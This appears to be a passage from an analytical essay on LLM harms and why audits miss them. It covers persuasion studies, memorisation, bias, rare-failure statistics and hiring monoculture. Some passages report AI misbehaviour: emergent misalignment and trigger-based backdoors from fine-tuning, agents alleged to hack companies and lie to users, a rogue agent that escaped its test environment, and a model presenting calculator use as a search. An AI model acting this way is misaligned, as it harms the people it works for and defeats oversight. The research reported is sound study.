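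Many teenagers have no therapist, and some would rather not talk to a person at all, so it would also be wrong to compare a chatbot only with a good therapist. Weidinger and colleagues quote Alison Darcy, the founder of the mental health company Woebot, who argued that removing the human removes the stigma. Darcy was selling such a product, but her point is plausible. Being willing to confide in a chatbot could help a lonely teenager, but it could also make bad advice more dangerous.

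### How well LLMs persuade

Researchers can measure the effect of persuasion on people directly. The largest experiment in this section is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), led by Kobi Hackenburg of the University of Oxford and published in *Science*. In it, 76,977 adults in the UK each talked with one of 19 LLMs about one of 707 political issues between December 2024 and May 2025. The researchers compared people's support for a policy across different versions of the conversation and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

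On average, a conversation moved people's views by 9.4 percentage points. The researchers estimated that a model combining the most persuasive features would move them by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Post-training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and telling it how to argue increased the effect by up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual, a common fear about AI, had a smaller effect than either.

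The most persuasive strategy was to give people a lot of facts and evidence, but the models' claims became less accurate as the models became more persuasive. In an average conversation, a model made 5.6 checkable claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. In the most persuasive conditions, it made 22.1, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. This raised the number of inaccurate claims per conversation from about one to about six or seven.

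The number of claims the models made mattered more for persuasion than whether the claims were false. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not persuade people significantly better. Inaccuracy therefore does not seem to have made the models persuasive, and it may be a by-product of making so many claims.

An audit of a language model may become outdated when the developer updates the model without renaming it. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's post-training between the August 2024 and March 2025 versions but kept the name. The later version was 3.5 points more persuasive, and the share of its claims that were accurate was about 12.5 points lower.

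The researchers acknowledge that the experiment used members of an online panel who had agreed to take part, and that it's unclear how many people would otherwise choose to sit through a long, fact-heavy political argument with a chatbot. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a separate experiment, published in *Nature*, with more than 2,000 participants. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris after about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured her.

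People can also resist a language model's attempts to persuade them. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics. It was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tests whether people can persuade as well as AI. Participants in the UK discussed a policy by text with either an AI or a human. The human persuaders included ordinary members of an online panel, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, among them four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to research them, and could win up to £1,000.

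| Human persuaders | Change in views, against a neutral chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary panel members | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coached debaters lost to the AI even though they had practised against it and seen what it would have said in their place. They wrote about 54 words per reply and took around 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers then limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. Its advantage therefore came largely from how much it could say and how fast.

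This is strong experimental evidence that LLMs can change minds, and the human baseline is unusually demanding. Whether changing someone's mind is harmful depends on the case. In another part of the study, the AI raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did by text. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite experiments that used chatbots to talk people into or out of conspiracy theories.

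### False answers

Pre-training teaches a model which words are likely, not which statements are true, so removing every false sentence from the training text would not stop the model from producing falsehoods. In an example from Weidinger and colleagues, a model trained on "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" may assign a fairly high probability to "Leila owns a cat", although nobody ever wrote it and it may be false. Many statements, such as "The sun is shining", are also true only at certain times and places, which the training text often doesn't record.

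In the *Science* experiment, an LLM with access to web search rated the accuracy of every claim from 0 to 100. Across all the conversations, it rated 81% of claims above 50, the researchers' threshold for counting a claim as accurate. On a sample of the claims, its ratings correlated closely (0.84) with those of professional fact-checkers.

Newer models were not always more accurate. In one of the three studies, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about 13 percentage points more than for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released more than two years earlier. The models all date from the first half of 2025 or before, and the researchers had told them to win an argument, so the figures don't measure how often a current chatbot is wrong when somebody asks it about the news or a tax form.

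The danger of false answers also depends on how much people trust the source. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that a model that is right 99% of the time could be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people would rely on the first and stop checking. If they are right, reducing the error rate won't necessarily reduce the harm. For example, if people act on 1% of the unreliable model's answers and 80% of the reliable model's, then for every 1,000 questions they act on five wrong answers from the unreliable model (1,000 × 0.5 × 0.01) and eight from the reliable one (1,000 × 0.01 × 0.8). But they also act on 792 correct answers from the reliable model and only five from the other, a large benefit to weigh against the three extra mistakes.

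Experiments provide strong evidence that LLMs produce false statements, but the evidence that those statements injure people, including the states' claims about medical advice, is mostly anecdotal. The right comparison for such advice is with what the person would have done without it, which might be to consult a doctor but might also be to search the web, ask a relative or do nothing.

### Text that models memorise

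An LLM does not keep a searchable copy of its training data, but it can still reproduce parts of it. Training can improve the model's predictions for a particular passage by storing that passage in the parameters, which researchers call memorisation. The probability of producing a passage word for word is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

If a model gives each correct token in a 100-token passage following a prompt a probability of 0.9, it will produce the whole passage about once in 38,000 attempts. If the probability is 0.99, it will do so more than a third of the time. A small improvement in prediction can therefore make a model much more likely to copy a passage exactly instead of producing something that vaguely resembles it.

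To measure how much a model copies from its training data, researchers have it generate a lot of text and search for exact matches in that data. According to Weidinger and colleagues, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues did this with GPT-2 and estimated that at least 0.1% of its outputs contained copied text, including some personal information that was available on the web. They found this text without using trick prompts. Larger models memorise more, and a model can memorise a text without showing the usual signs of overfitting, which means learning the training examples too closely to do well on new ones.

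GPT-2 is a very old model, so its rate can't be applied to current ones, but the study does establish the mechanism by experiment. In at least one well-documented case from real use, a chatbot called Lee Luda, released by the Korean company ScatterLab, disclosed names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data. Users brought a class action, and the company had to pay a fine for collecting their data without consent.

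A chatbot's privacy leaks should be compared with what a search engine can already find. Repeating a home address that is easy to find online does little extra harm. The harm is greater if the address came from a private conversation, as with Lee Luda, or from a page that its owner has since deleted. Users also volunteer a lot of information. Weidinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which people revealed more about themselves to a chatbot that seemed human than to one that seemed like a machine.

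Assessing copyright harms requires distinguishing memorisation from imitation. A model that reproduces a chapter of a novel has copied it, and an auditor can check this by comparing the texts. But a model may also take some of the novelist's readers by writing a new story in the same style, without copying a sentence. Comparing texts would not detect this second harm, which Weidinger and colleagues listed as anticipated. They also note that cheap substitutes could give more people access to educational and creative work.

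Memorisation can also make an auditor's tests unreliable. One LLM scored 44.7 on a set of questions, but its score fell to 22.0 when researchers removed the questions it could have answered by copying from its training data.

### Stereotypes and unequal performance

Discrimination was the best-documented harm in 2021, and most of the evidence came from experiments. When researchers asked GPT-3 to complete analogies, it linked "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23% of cases and "Jewish" to "money" in 5%. In GPT-3's stories, characters with female-sounding names were more likely to appear in plots about family and appearance. GPT models also worked better in English than in other languages. Some widely spoken languages had hardly any suitable training data, including Javanese, which has more than 80 million speakers.

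These tests show that a model stereotypes people, but not that anybody lost a job or a loan because of it. Weidinger and colleagues distinguish "representational" harm, such as demeaning a group, from "allocational" harm, such as denying its members an opportunity. Allocational harm depends on how somebody uses the model, so testing the model alone gives only weak evidence of it. Résumé tests that vary only the name give better evidence, because they imitate a real hiring decision. The baseline for comparison is a human recruiter, who may discriminate too.

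Some stereotypes are visible only across many answers. A single story with a male villain is unobjectionable, but a model might never write a female one. Fixing one problem can also create another. Filters for toxic language wrongly flag harmless sentences in African American English more often than other harmless sentences, so a developer who relies on them may silence some of the people the filters were meant to protect.

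### Energy, work and deliberate misuse

Weidinger and colleagues classed the environmental harm from running LLMs as observed, but acknowledged that robust data was lacking. They cited estimates from Amazon and Nvidia that running models accounted for 80% to 90% of machine-learning computing, and training for the rest. These observational figures come from companies that sell computing power, and they don't measure the total amount of computing. A fair assessment would subtract the energy people would have used to do the same work without an LLM, and allow for the possibility that cheaper models lead people to use them more.

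The 2021 paper's evidence on jobs consisted of forecasts. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expected fewer customer-service workers by 2029 but more translators, even though translation software was improving. Weidinger and colleagues thought mass unemployment was unlikely in the short term and worried more about low-paid, monotonous work, such as checking a model's output for errors. An audit of a model could not measure either unemployment or the spread of such work.

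In 2021, all four malicious uses were only anticipated, though there had been demonstrations. A student used GPT-3 to write a blog post that reached the top of the news site Hacker News, and few readers noticed that an LLM had written it. In another experiment, experts believed fake reports of security threats that GPT-2 had produced. But people had spread propaganda without LLMs for years. By one estimate, simple bots had posted about a fifth of all tweets on the 2016 US presidential election. Hackenburg and colleagues now cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations use AI to hold two-way text conversations with the public. Social networks, meanwhile, use LLMs to find hate speech.

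The 2021 categories do not fully cover cyber attacks by today's models. Weidinger and colleagues considered a person who asks a model to write a virus, but they left out risks that depended on capabilities several years away, so their list does not include attacks that no person intended. The eight states allege that OpenAI created AI agents that hacked into companies, lied to their users and wrote themselves new instructions. Those are allegations, and OpenAI says that it is reviewing what it calls "misaligned models". But at least one serious incident did come to light in July 2026, when, according to Fortune, a rogue AI agent hacked into another AI company.

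## What does scale add to a harm?

A fault that appears in one use per million would hardly have mattered in most single-purpose systems. Pymetrics' hiring models processed about 4.2 million applications in four years, so a fault that rare would have affected about four of them. In an LLM that holds a billion conversations a day, the same fault would appear 1,000 times a day. The risk in each use is the same, but many more people are harmed, and testers are unlikely to see the fault before release.

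Scale can also do harm by making decisions more uniform. If many employers use models that make the same mistakes, they may wrongly reject the same people.

### Testing for rare failures

Suppose that a model fails in a share p of conversations, and that an auditor runs n independent tests. The chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p with 95% confidence, the auditor needs enough tests to bring that chance down to 5%:

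(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so n ≈ 3/p

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed LLMs process billions a day. If an auditor runs 1,000 tests and sees no failures, the auditor can rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. This follows from the rule of three, which sets the upper limit at three divided by the number of tests. At a billion conversations a day, a rate just below 0.3% would mean almost three million failures daily. To rule out a rate of one failure per million, the auditor would need about three million tests without a failure.

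The rule applies to any system, including COMPAS, but only if the tests resemble real use and the auditor recognises every failure. An auditor who tested a chatbot on three million exam questions would learn very little about how it treats a frightened teenager.

If a model's benefits grow in step with its harms, the balance between them stays the same, so a larger total of harm doesn't by itself make the model worse. But a single audit covers every conversation the model will have, so the same effort can prevent more harm when more people use it. For some dangers, the total also matters more than the rate, because one success is enough. If each of 10,000 attempts to get instructions for a chemical weapon has a one in 10,000 chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 63%.

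### People in crisis

Scale also turns small percentages into large numbers of people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is 750,000 people at 500 million weekly users, the figure OpenAI had given that spring, and it would be 1.5 million at a billion. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% may be unusually attached to ChatGPT. These groups overlap, so the percentages can't be added.

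As with the lawsuits, these figures don't show that ChatGPT caused the distress. They reflect only what users write, and could look much the same whether ChatGPT worsened that distress, eased it or had no effect.

The counts are also uncertain. OpenAI compares finding users in danger to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 users are in danger, and a detector catches 90 of them but also flags 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag about 190 people, about 100 of them wrongly, and miss ten who are in danger.

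The figures show how many people depend on ChatGPT's behaviour in a crisis. Even a small share of bad replies could reach thousands of them.

### How often the model itself fails

OpenAI has since measured bad replies directly. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with the users' identities removed, deleted the last reply, and had a new model write another. A separate LLM checked the new reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers ran the same checks on the new model's real conversations to test their predicted rates. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

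| Replies that broke the rules, per 100,000 in real use | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |

A rate of 3.7 per 100,000 replies is 37,000 per billion. That rate comes from about 26 replies, give or take five, in a GPT-5.4 sample of about 700,000, so chance could account for some of the apparent improvement in self-harm replies. The other rows show that a newer model can be better in one respect and worse in another.

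These rates can't be reliably combined with OpenAI's 2025 estimate that 50 in every 100,000 messages contain signs of suicidal thinking, because the two estimates use different definitions and different samples. Together they don't support the conclusion that ChatGPT failed about one such person in nine. Williams and colleagues studied only the "Thinking" versions of the models, and left out business customers, conversations with attached files, Temporary Chats, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data. People may well choose a temporary chat for the subjects that matter most here.

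Even this method can't reliably detect a failure that occurs once in a million messages. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that, with about 700,000 replies, researchers could count on discovering a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred more often than about once in 35,000 replies. For behaviour they already knew to look for, the limit was about one in 200,000 messages. A failure slightly rarer than that could still happen almost 5,000 times a day in a system that handles a billion messages daily.

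The forecasts can also be badly wrong above the limit. They were typically off by a factor of 1.5, but one was too low by a factor of 21. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser to do sums while presenting this as a search, per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real product, which they expect they can reduce.

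Conversations are private, and OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't see this kind of evidence. Williams and colleagues tried their method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, but they still gave a rough idea of the common failures. Even if a failure never appears in 100,000 conversations, though, the rule of three means an auditor can't rule out that it occurs at a rate below about one in 33,000.

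### Estimating what a test did not find

Some methods can reveal rare failures without millions of tests, but they need extra assumptions. Jones and colleagues note that an LLM can answer the same question differently each time, so a question that gets a safe answer once may still have a small chance of getting a dangerous one the next time. They estimate that chance for every question in a test set, either by asking repeatedly or by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words. They then use the riskiest few questions to predict how risky the worst question would be in a much larger set.

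If Q(n) is the chance of a dangerous answer to the riskiest one in n questions, they found that −ln Q(n) tends to shrink as a power of n:

−ln Q(n) ≈ C × n⁻ᵏ

Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a one in nine million chance of getting a dangerous answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 3,000 chance. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are about 16 and 8, so the value halves when the set grows tenfold. If this pattern continues, the riskiest of 10,000 questions would be at 4, or a one in 55 chance, and the riskiest of 100,000 would be at 2, or about one in seven. An auditor who asked the first 1,000 questions once each would probably have seen nothing wrong.

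Jones and colleagues tested a method for forecasting risk at large scale from a smaller set of questions. They used requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological substances, and models from Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 families. When they used 900 questions to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Forecasts this imprecise are useful as warnings but are a weak basis for certifying a model. The method also assumes that the test questions are a fair sample of what people will ask later, but users change their habits.

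Another approach breaks a rare event into more common steps. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, first look for prompts that produce somewhat bad behaviour, then search near those for worse, and so on. If F₁, F₂, …, Fₘ are increasingly severe events, each contained in the one before, then

P(Fₘ) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(Fₘ | Fₘ₋₁)

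Six steps that each have a one in ten chance multiply to a one in a million chance, and an auditor can estimate the chance of each step from a modest number of tests. Ordinary red-teaming also looks for the worst cases, but it doesn't show how likely they were to begin with. Eshra and colleagues needed as few as 200 tests. But they measured answers that were far too long or repetitive, which are easy to score, and their prompts were artificial strings of words. They warn that their probabilities don't estimate what happens in real use.

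### Why better advice can produce worse hiring

An auditor who looks at one decision-maker at a time can miss a common failure. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) set out the standard theory of this problem in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. People had already worried that a shared algorithm could fail everywhere at once when conditions changed, as a single disease can destroy a crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that sharing an algorithm can do harm even under normal conditions.

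In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

In an example with invented numbers, one of three candidates is excellent and the other two are ordinary. A human evaluator ranks the excellent candidate first 50% of the time, second 30% and last 20%. The algorithm does a little better, with 55%, 26% and 19%.

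If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires the excellent candidate whenever the algorithm ranks that person in the top two, which happens 81% of the time. If both use people, the first firm hires the excellent candidate 50% of the time. When it hires an ordinary candidate instead, the second firm has a 65% chance of hiring the excellent one (the 50% chance of ranking that person first, plus half of the 30% chance of ranking them second). Together they succeed 82.5% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.65). Human ranking gives a better result here, despite being less accurate, because the second firm's ranking is independent of the first's.

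But neither firm has a reason to go back to people on its own. If its rival uses the algorithm, a firm's chance of hiring the excellent candidate is 40.5% with the algorithm and 39.6% without it. If its rival uses people, the figures are 44.5% and 41.3%. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two fairly natural conditions on the rankings, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does better with the algorithm even though both would do better if both used people.

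They did not show how large the loss is, and in the example it is only 1.5 points. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, whose first author is a different Kleinberg, proved a limit on the loss for any number of firms. Once no firm can gain by changing its own choice, the people hired are together worth at least half as much as under the best possible arrangement. The paper calls monoculture "not that bad", although losing half would be serious. The result requires every ranking to be more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. If the rankings are systematically biased, the guarantee weakens, and with enough bias it disappears.

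### Different models, similar mistakes

Pymetrics produced repeated rejections because employers shared a vendor and sometimes a model. An employer could avoid that by choosing another vendor. Switching may not be enough with LLMs, because their developers train on much of the same public text and use similar methods afterwards. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) studied whether systems built from shared components tend to fail the same people, though not with LLMs.

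Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. They looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two models that are both right must agree. In one set of 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would give 33%. In a larger set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models.

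Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, agreed more. The more accurate two models were, the more their mistakes coincided, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If that pattern continues, employers will find it harder to get an independent second opinion from a different model as models become more accurate.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 LLMs rate 60 real résumés for 30 real jobs. They then simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people independently, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm used an LLM picked at random, about 20% got none. All the firms were filling the same job, so some of those applicants were unsuitable for it.

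In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) studied which job applicants language models reject. They tested ten open-weight models from ten developers on 76 occupations that usually require a degree. For each occupation they wrote ten prompts, each with a vacancy and two invented applicants, and asked the model whom to interview. They then changed one applicant's name and graduation year to suggest a different race, gender and age, which gave eight versions of the same person. Each model saw every version 20 times, with the order of the applicants reversed in half of those trials, and so made 121,600 decisions.

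They counted a person as systemically rejected if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time, a slightly looser standard than rejection by all ten. They ran the test on the models after pre-training and again after post-training.

| | After pre-training only | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic rejection, all versions | 5.6% | 17.3% |
| Group with the lowest rate | 2.9% | 12.2% |
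| Group with the highest rate | 8.3% | 21.7% |
| Variation in choices explained by qualifications | 9.3% | 16.5% |
| Variation explained by race, gender and age | 1.5% | 1.6% |

Age made the most difference. After post-training, older applicants had an average systemic rejection rate of 20.1%, against 14.5% for younger ones. Post-training lowered an older applicant's chance of selection by 3.6 percentage points on average, and lowered it in eight of the ten models. The researchers could examine each stage of post-training separately for one model, Olmo 3. Its bias against older applicants roughly doubled when the developer trained it on examples of good answers, which was also the stage that most improved its attention to qualifications.

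### What an audit of one model would miss

If ten models each reject half of all applicants and make their decisions independently, all ten will reject about one applicant in 1,000. If the models are identical, all ten will reject half of the applicants. An auditor who examines any one model will find the same rejection rate in both cases, because the cases differ only in whether the models reject the same people.

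Small biases in the same direction add up when people apply to many employers, and an audit of each model alone can miss them. In six of the ten post-trained models, the selection rates for younger and older applicants differed by about five percentage points or less. If a model selects 52.5% of younger applicants and 47.5% of older ones, the impact ratio is 0.90, and the model would pass the four-fifths rule if an auditor applied it to age. That model rejects older applicants about 11% more often than younger ones. Across all ten models, however, older applicants were 39% more likely to be rejected by almost every model (20.1% versus 14.5%).

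To detect errors that models share, an auditor has to give the same applicants to several models and compare the results person by person. This need not be expensive. Kim and colleagues point out that public benchmarks already test many models on the same questions, so the data often exists. Someone still has to be responsible for comparing the results, and Bone and colleagues suggest a central regulator, since no single employer can observe the problem. This complicates the case for LLM audits, because an audit of one developer, model or product would also miss shared errors, however well the auditor knew LLMs.

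### How much of the agreement is harmful?

Much of the increase that Bone and colleagues found, from 5.6% to 17.3%, may be good for employers. Models agree more when they all identify the better-qualified person, and qualifications explained more of their choices after post-training. The researchers attribute most of the increase to this. A high overall rate of systemic rejection is also weak evidence of harm because every contest in the test has a loser. Ten perfect and unbiased models would all reject the weaker applicant every time, and the rate would approach 50%.

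The difference between groups is stronger evidence, because the qualifications were the same in all eight versions. Even here, whether the difference grew depends on how one measures it. The gap between the highest and lowest rates grew from 5.4 to 9.5 points, but the ratio between them fell from almost three to less than two.

The same number of people may find work even when many firms reject the same applicants. When Kim and colleagues simulated a market with 60 applicants and 30 jobs, the number of jobs was the same whichever models the firms used. Applicants who found a job got one they liked better when all the firms used the same LLM, because the applicants it favoured had several offers to choose from. Sharing an LLM also reduced the disadvantage of sending only a few applications. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job when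 firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they shared an LLM. The people harmed are those the shared model ranks low, and applying elsewhere does little to help them.

Neither study observed employers using LLMs to hire. Bone and colleagues tested models with between 14 and 35 billion parameters, small by current standards, and described each applicant by a name, a job title, a degree and a short list of skills, which is less information than a full résumé gives. When the researchers asked the models to rate one applicant at a time instead of choosing between two, the group rates after post-training rose to between 47% and 55%, so the rates depend heavily on the prompt. Older applicants still did worse. Larger models might be less biased, but Kim and colleagues' results give no reason to expect them to be more independent of each other.

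Human recruiters are biased too. In Patrick Kline and colleagues' experiment with invented applications, employers were 2.1 percentage points less likely to contact Black applicants than white ones. The post-trained models tended to favour Black applicants slightly, and also tended to favour women. Replacing recruiters with these models might therefore reduce one kind of discrimination and increase another. But discrimination varied a great deal between the companies in Kline's study, so an applicant treated unfairly by one might be treated more fairly by another. A bias that most models share makes that less likely.

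The best argument for shared models is that a developer can correct them for everyone at once. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update, together with other new safeguards, cut ChatGPT's unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by 65%. Nobody could retrain thousands of recruiters or counsellors that quickly. A bad update spreads just as fast, as the GPT-4o episode showed, so the advantage depends on somebody noticing the fault. The advantage is also much smaller when models from ten developers share a fault, because each developer would have to correct its own. A developer that tested only its own model might see a gap of a few points and no reason to act.

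## What does adaptability add to a harm?

Adapting a model can introduce new faults after an audit has finished, in addition to the existing faults that scale multiplies. OpenAI builds and runs ChatGPT, so it can measure how the product fails and replace a faulty model within a day or two. It has much less control over its models once other companies build them into their own products. Those companies write new instructions, train the model further and connect it to other software. An auditor who examined the original model carefully may still know little about how one of these products behaves.

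### Four ways to change a model

| Route | What changes | Who controls it | Does an earlier audit result hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | What the model reads; its parameters stay the same | The deployer and the user | Only for similar prompts |
| Fine-tuning | The parameters | The deployer chooses the data; the developer may run the training | Only if new tests confirm it |
| Tools | What the model can look up and do | The deployer and the tools' suppliers | Perhaps for its text, but not for its actions |
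| Open weights | Anything, including the safeguards | Anyone who downloads the model | For the published file, but not for altered copies |

Changing the prompt is the easiest way to adapt a model. A deployer can turn a model into a tutor or a debt collector with a page of instructions, and rewrite them the next day. Small changes can have large effects, as Bone and colleagues found when they changed the question they put to hiring models. Deployers can test for such effects. The US Department of Energy describes a platform called Stormbreaker, on which users vary a component, such as the prompt or the tools, and measure the difference it makes. The platform is meant for electricity companies and grid operators, among others.

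Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters and can unintentionally weaken its safeguards. LinkedIn found this and added new safety training. A deployer who did not add such training could not rely on tests of the original model.

An LLM by itself only produces text, but a deployer can connect it to software that sends emails, makes payments or runs code. A reader may catch a false sentence in a chat before acting on it, but if the model can make payments, the same mistake may send money to the wrong person before anyone reads it. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing a model in isolation understates the risk of cyber attacks, because the danger comes from combining the model with tools and the freedom to use them. The firm is a consultancy with a commercial interest in the subject, but it can point to a real case. The AI agent that hacked into another AI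 company in July 2026 had first escaped from its test environment.

With open weights, anyone can make all these changes without telling the developer. Publishing the weights does help auditors in one way, because the original file never changes and other people can repeat a test on the same model years later. But finding that the model refuses dangerous requests gives little protection if users can remove the refusals, and the developer can't recall the copies.

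The number of possible systems grows quickly. With 20 different prompts, five fine-tuned versions and ten tools that can each be on or off, one model gives 20 × 5 × 2¹⁰ = 102,400 configurations, more than any auditor could test. If an auditor shows that a model can do something dangerous in one configuration, it can probably do it in many others. A finding that the model doesn't do something is less likely to carry over, because a new prompt or tool may be enough to change the result.

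### Emergent misalignment

Some of the best evidence on fine-tuning comes from an experiment whose result surprised the researchers. Betley, Tan and colleagues first described it in *Emergent Misalignment* in February 2025. Betley, Warncke and colleagues reported further experiments in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, 2026).

They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 invented examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant replies with code that has a security flaw. The requests did not mention security, and the replies contained no comment or warning. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, while the original model rarely did.

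The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions unrelated to insecure code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. Another LLM scored the answers for harm and filtered out incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, meaning harmful ones that its developers had not intended, 20% of the time. It praised Nazi ideology, wrote that AI should enslave humans, and suggested that a user who was tired of her husband hire a killer. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

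To find the cause, the researchers changed the training data. A model trained in much the same way on secure code did not behave similarly. Neither did a model trained on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, for a purpose such as teaching. The flaws in the code therefore can't explain the result by themselves. Betley and colleagues suggest that the intent implied by the examples makes the difference. Someone who secretly adds a flaw to another person's program is acting against that person, and the model may learn this general attitude along with the coding habit.

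The researchers also compared the model trained on insecure code with models they had trained to stop refusing harmful requests, which did not become broadly misaligned. The insecure-code model usually still refused such requests but gave harmful answers to harmless questions, so an auditor who checked only for refusals could have passed it. The researchers produced other models that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a specific word. An auditor who didn't know the trigger would probably have seen nothing wrong.

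Checking the training data for harmful content may not be enough either. In the *Nature* paper, the researchers told an LLM to be evil and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then removed that instruction from the data and fine-tuned GPT-4o on almost 15,000 of the sequences. Many included numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, but the data contained no harmful advice. The resulting model also gave misaligned answers, mostly when the questions had the same format as the training data. Models trained on ordinary number sequences gave almost no such answers.

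Format also affected the insecure-code models. All of them gave misaligned answers more often when the researchers asked for answers in the form of Python code, including some that had seemed normal when asked the questions in plain English. An audit in a chat window could therefore miss a problem that appears when a company uses the same model inside its software.

These experiments are strong evidence that narrow training can change unrelated behaviour, but weaker evidence that it often does so in real products. Few companies would train a model entirely on bad examples. Another team, cited by Betley and colleagues, found that the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure, and that a little further training on good examples greatly reduced it. Most of the datasets in this research are also at least partly artificial. When that team used incorrect answers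 written by people, the model became broadly misaligned, but the misalignment was closely tied to incoherence, which a deployer would be more likely to notice. Betley and colleagues acknowledge that their test questions may not predict harm in practice.

The effect was stronger in more capable models. It was almost absent in the weaker ones, appeared in about 20% of GPT-4o's answers, and rose to about 50% with GPT-4.1, the most recent model tested. Anyone who tried this fine-tuning only on weaker models might have concluded it was safe.

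### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that a larger model's abilities cannot always be predicted from smaller ones. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. If small models all score close to zero on a task, their results don't show at what scale the score will rise. An auditor may therefore not know what to test for before the larger model exists.

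Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that such jumps can come from the way researchers keep score. Suppose that an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability q, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability

P = q¹⁰

As q rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, P rises from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. Someone who looked only at complete answers would see almost nothing and then a sudden leap, even though the number of correct tokens had risen steadily.

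This does not explain every jump. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that a network can't solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers. Changing the metric would not remove that threshold, although the setting is much simpler than a commercial LLM. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, finds that finer measures smooth out some jumps but not others. For instance, when researchers train the same kind of model from several random starting points, the results can fall into two separate groups instead of clustering around an average.

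For an auditor, the dispute is partly about which measurements to collect. With a finer measure, an auditor may notice an ability before it fully appears, but only if somebody has thought to measure that ability. Even if the underlying progress is smooth, the harm may increase suddenly. For example, a model that steadily improves at attacking computer networks may do little damage until an attack succeeds, and then it could do a great deal.

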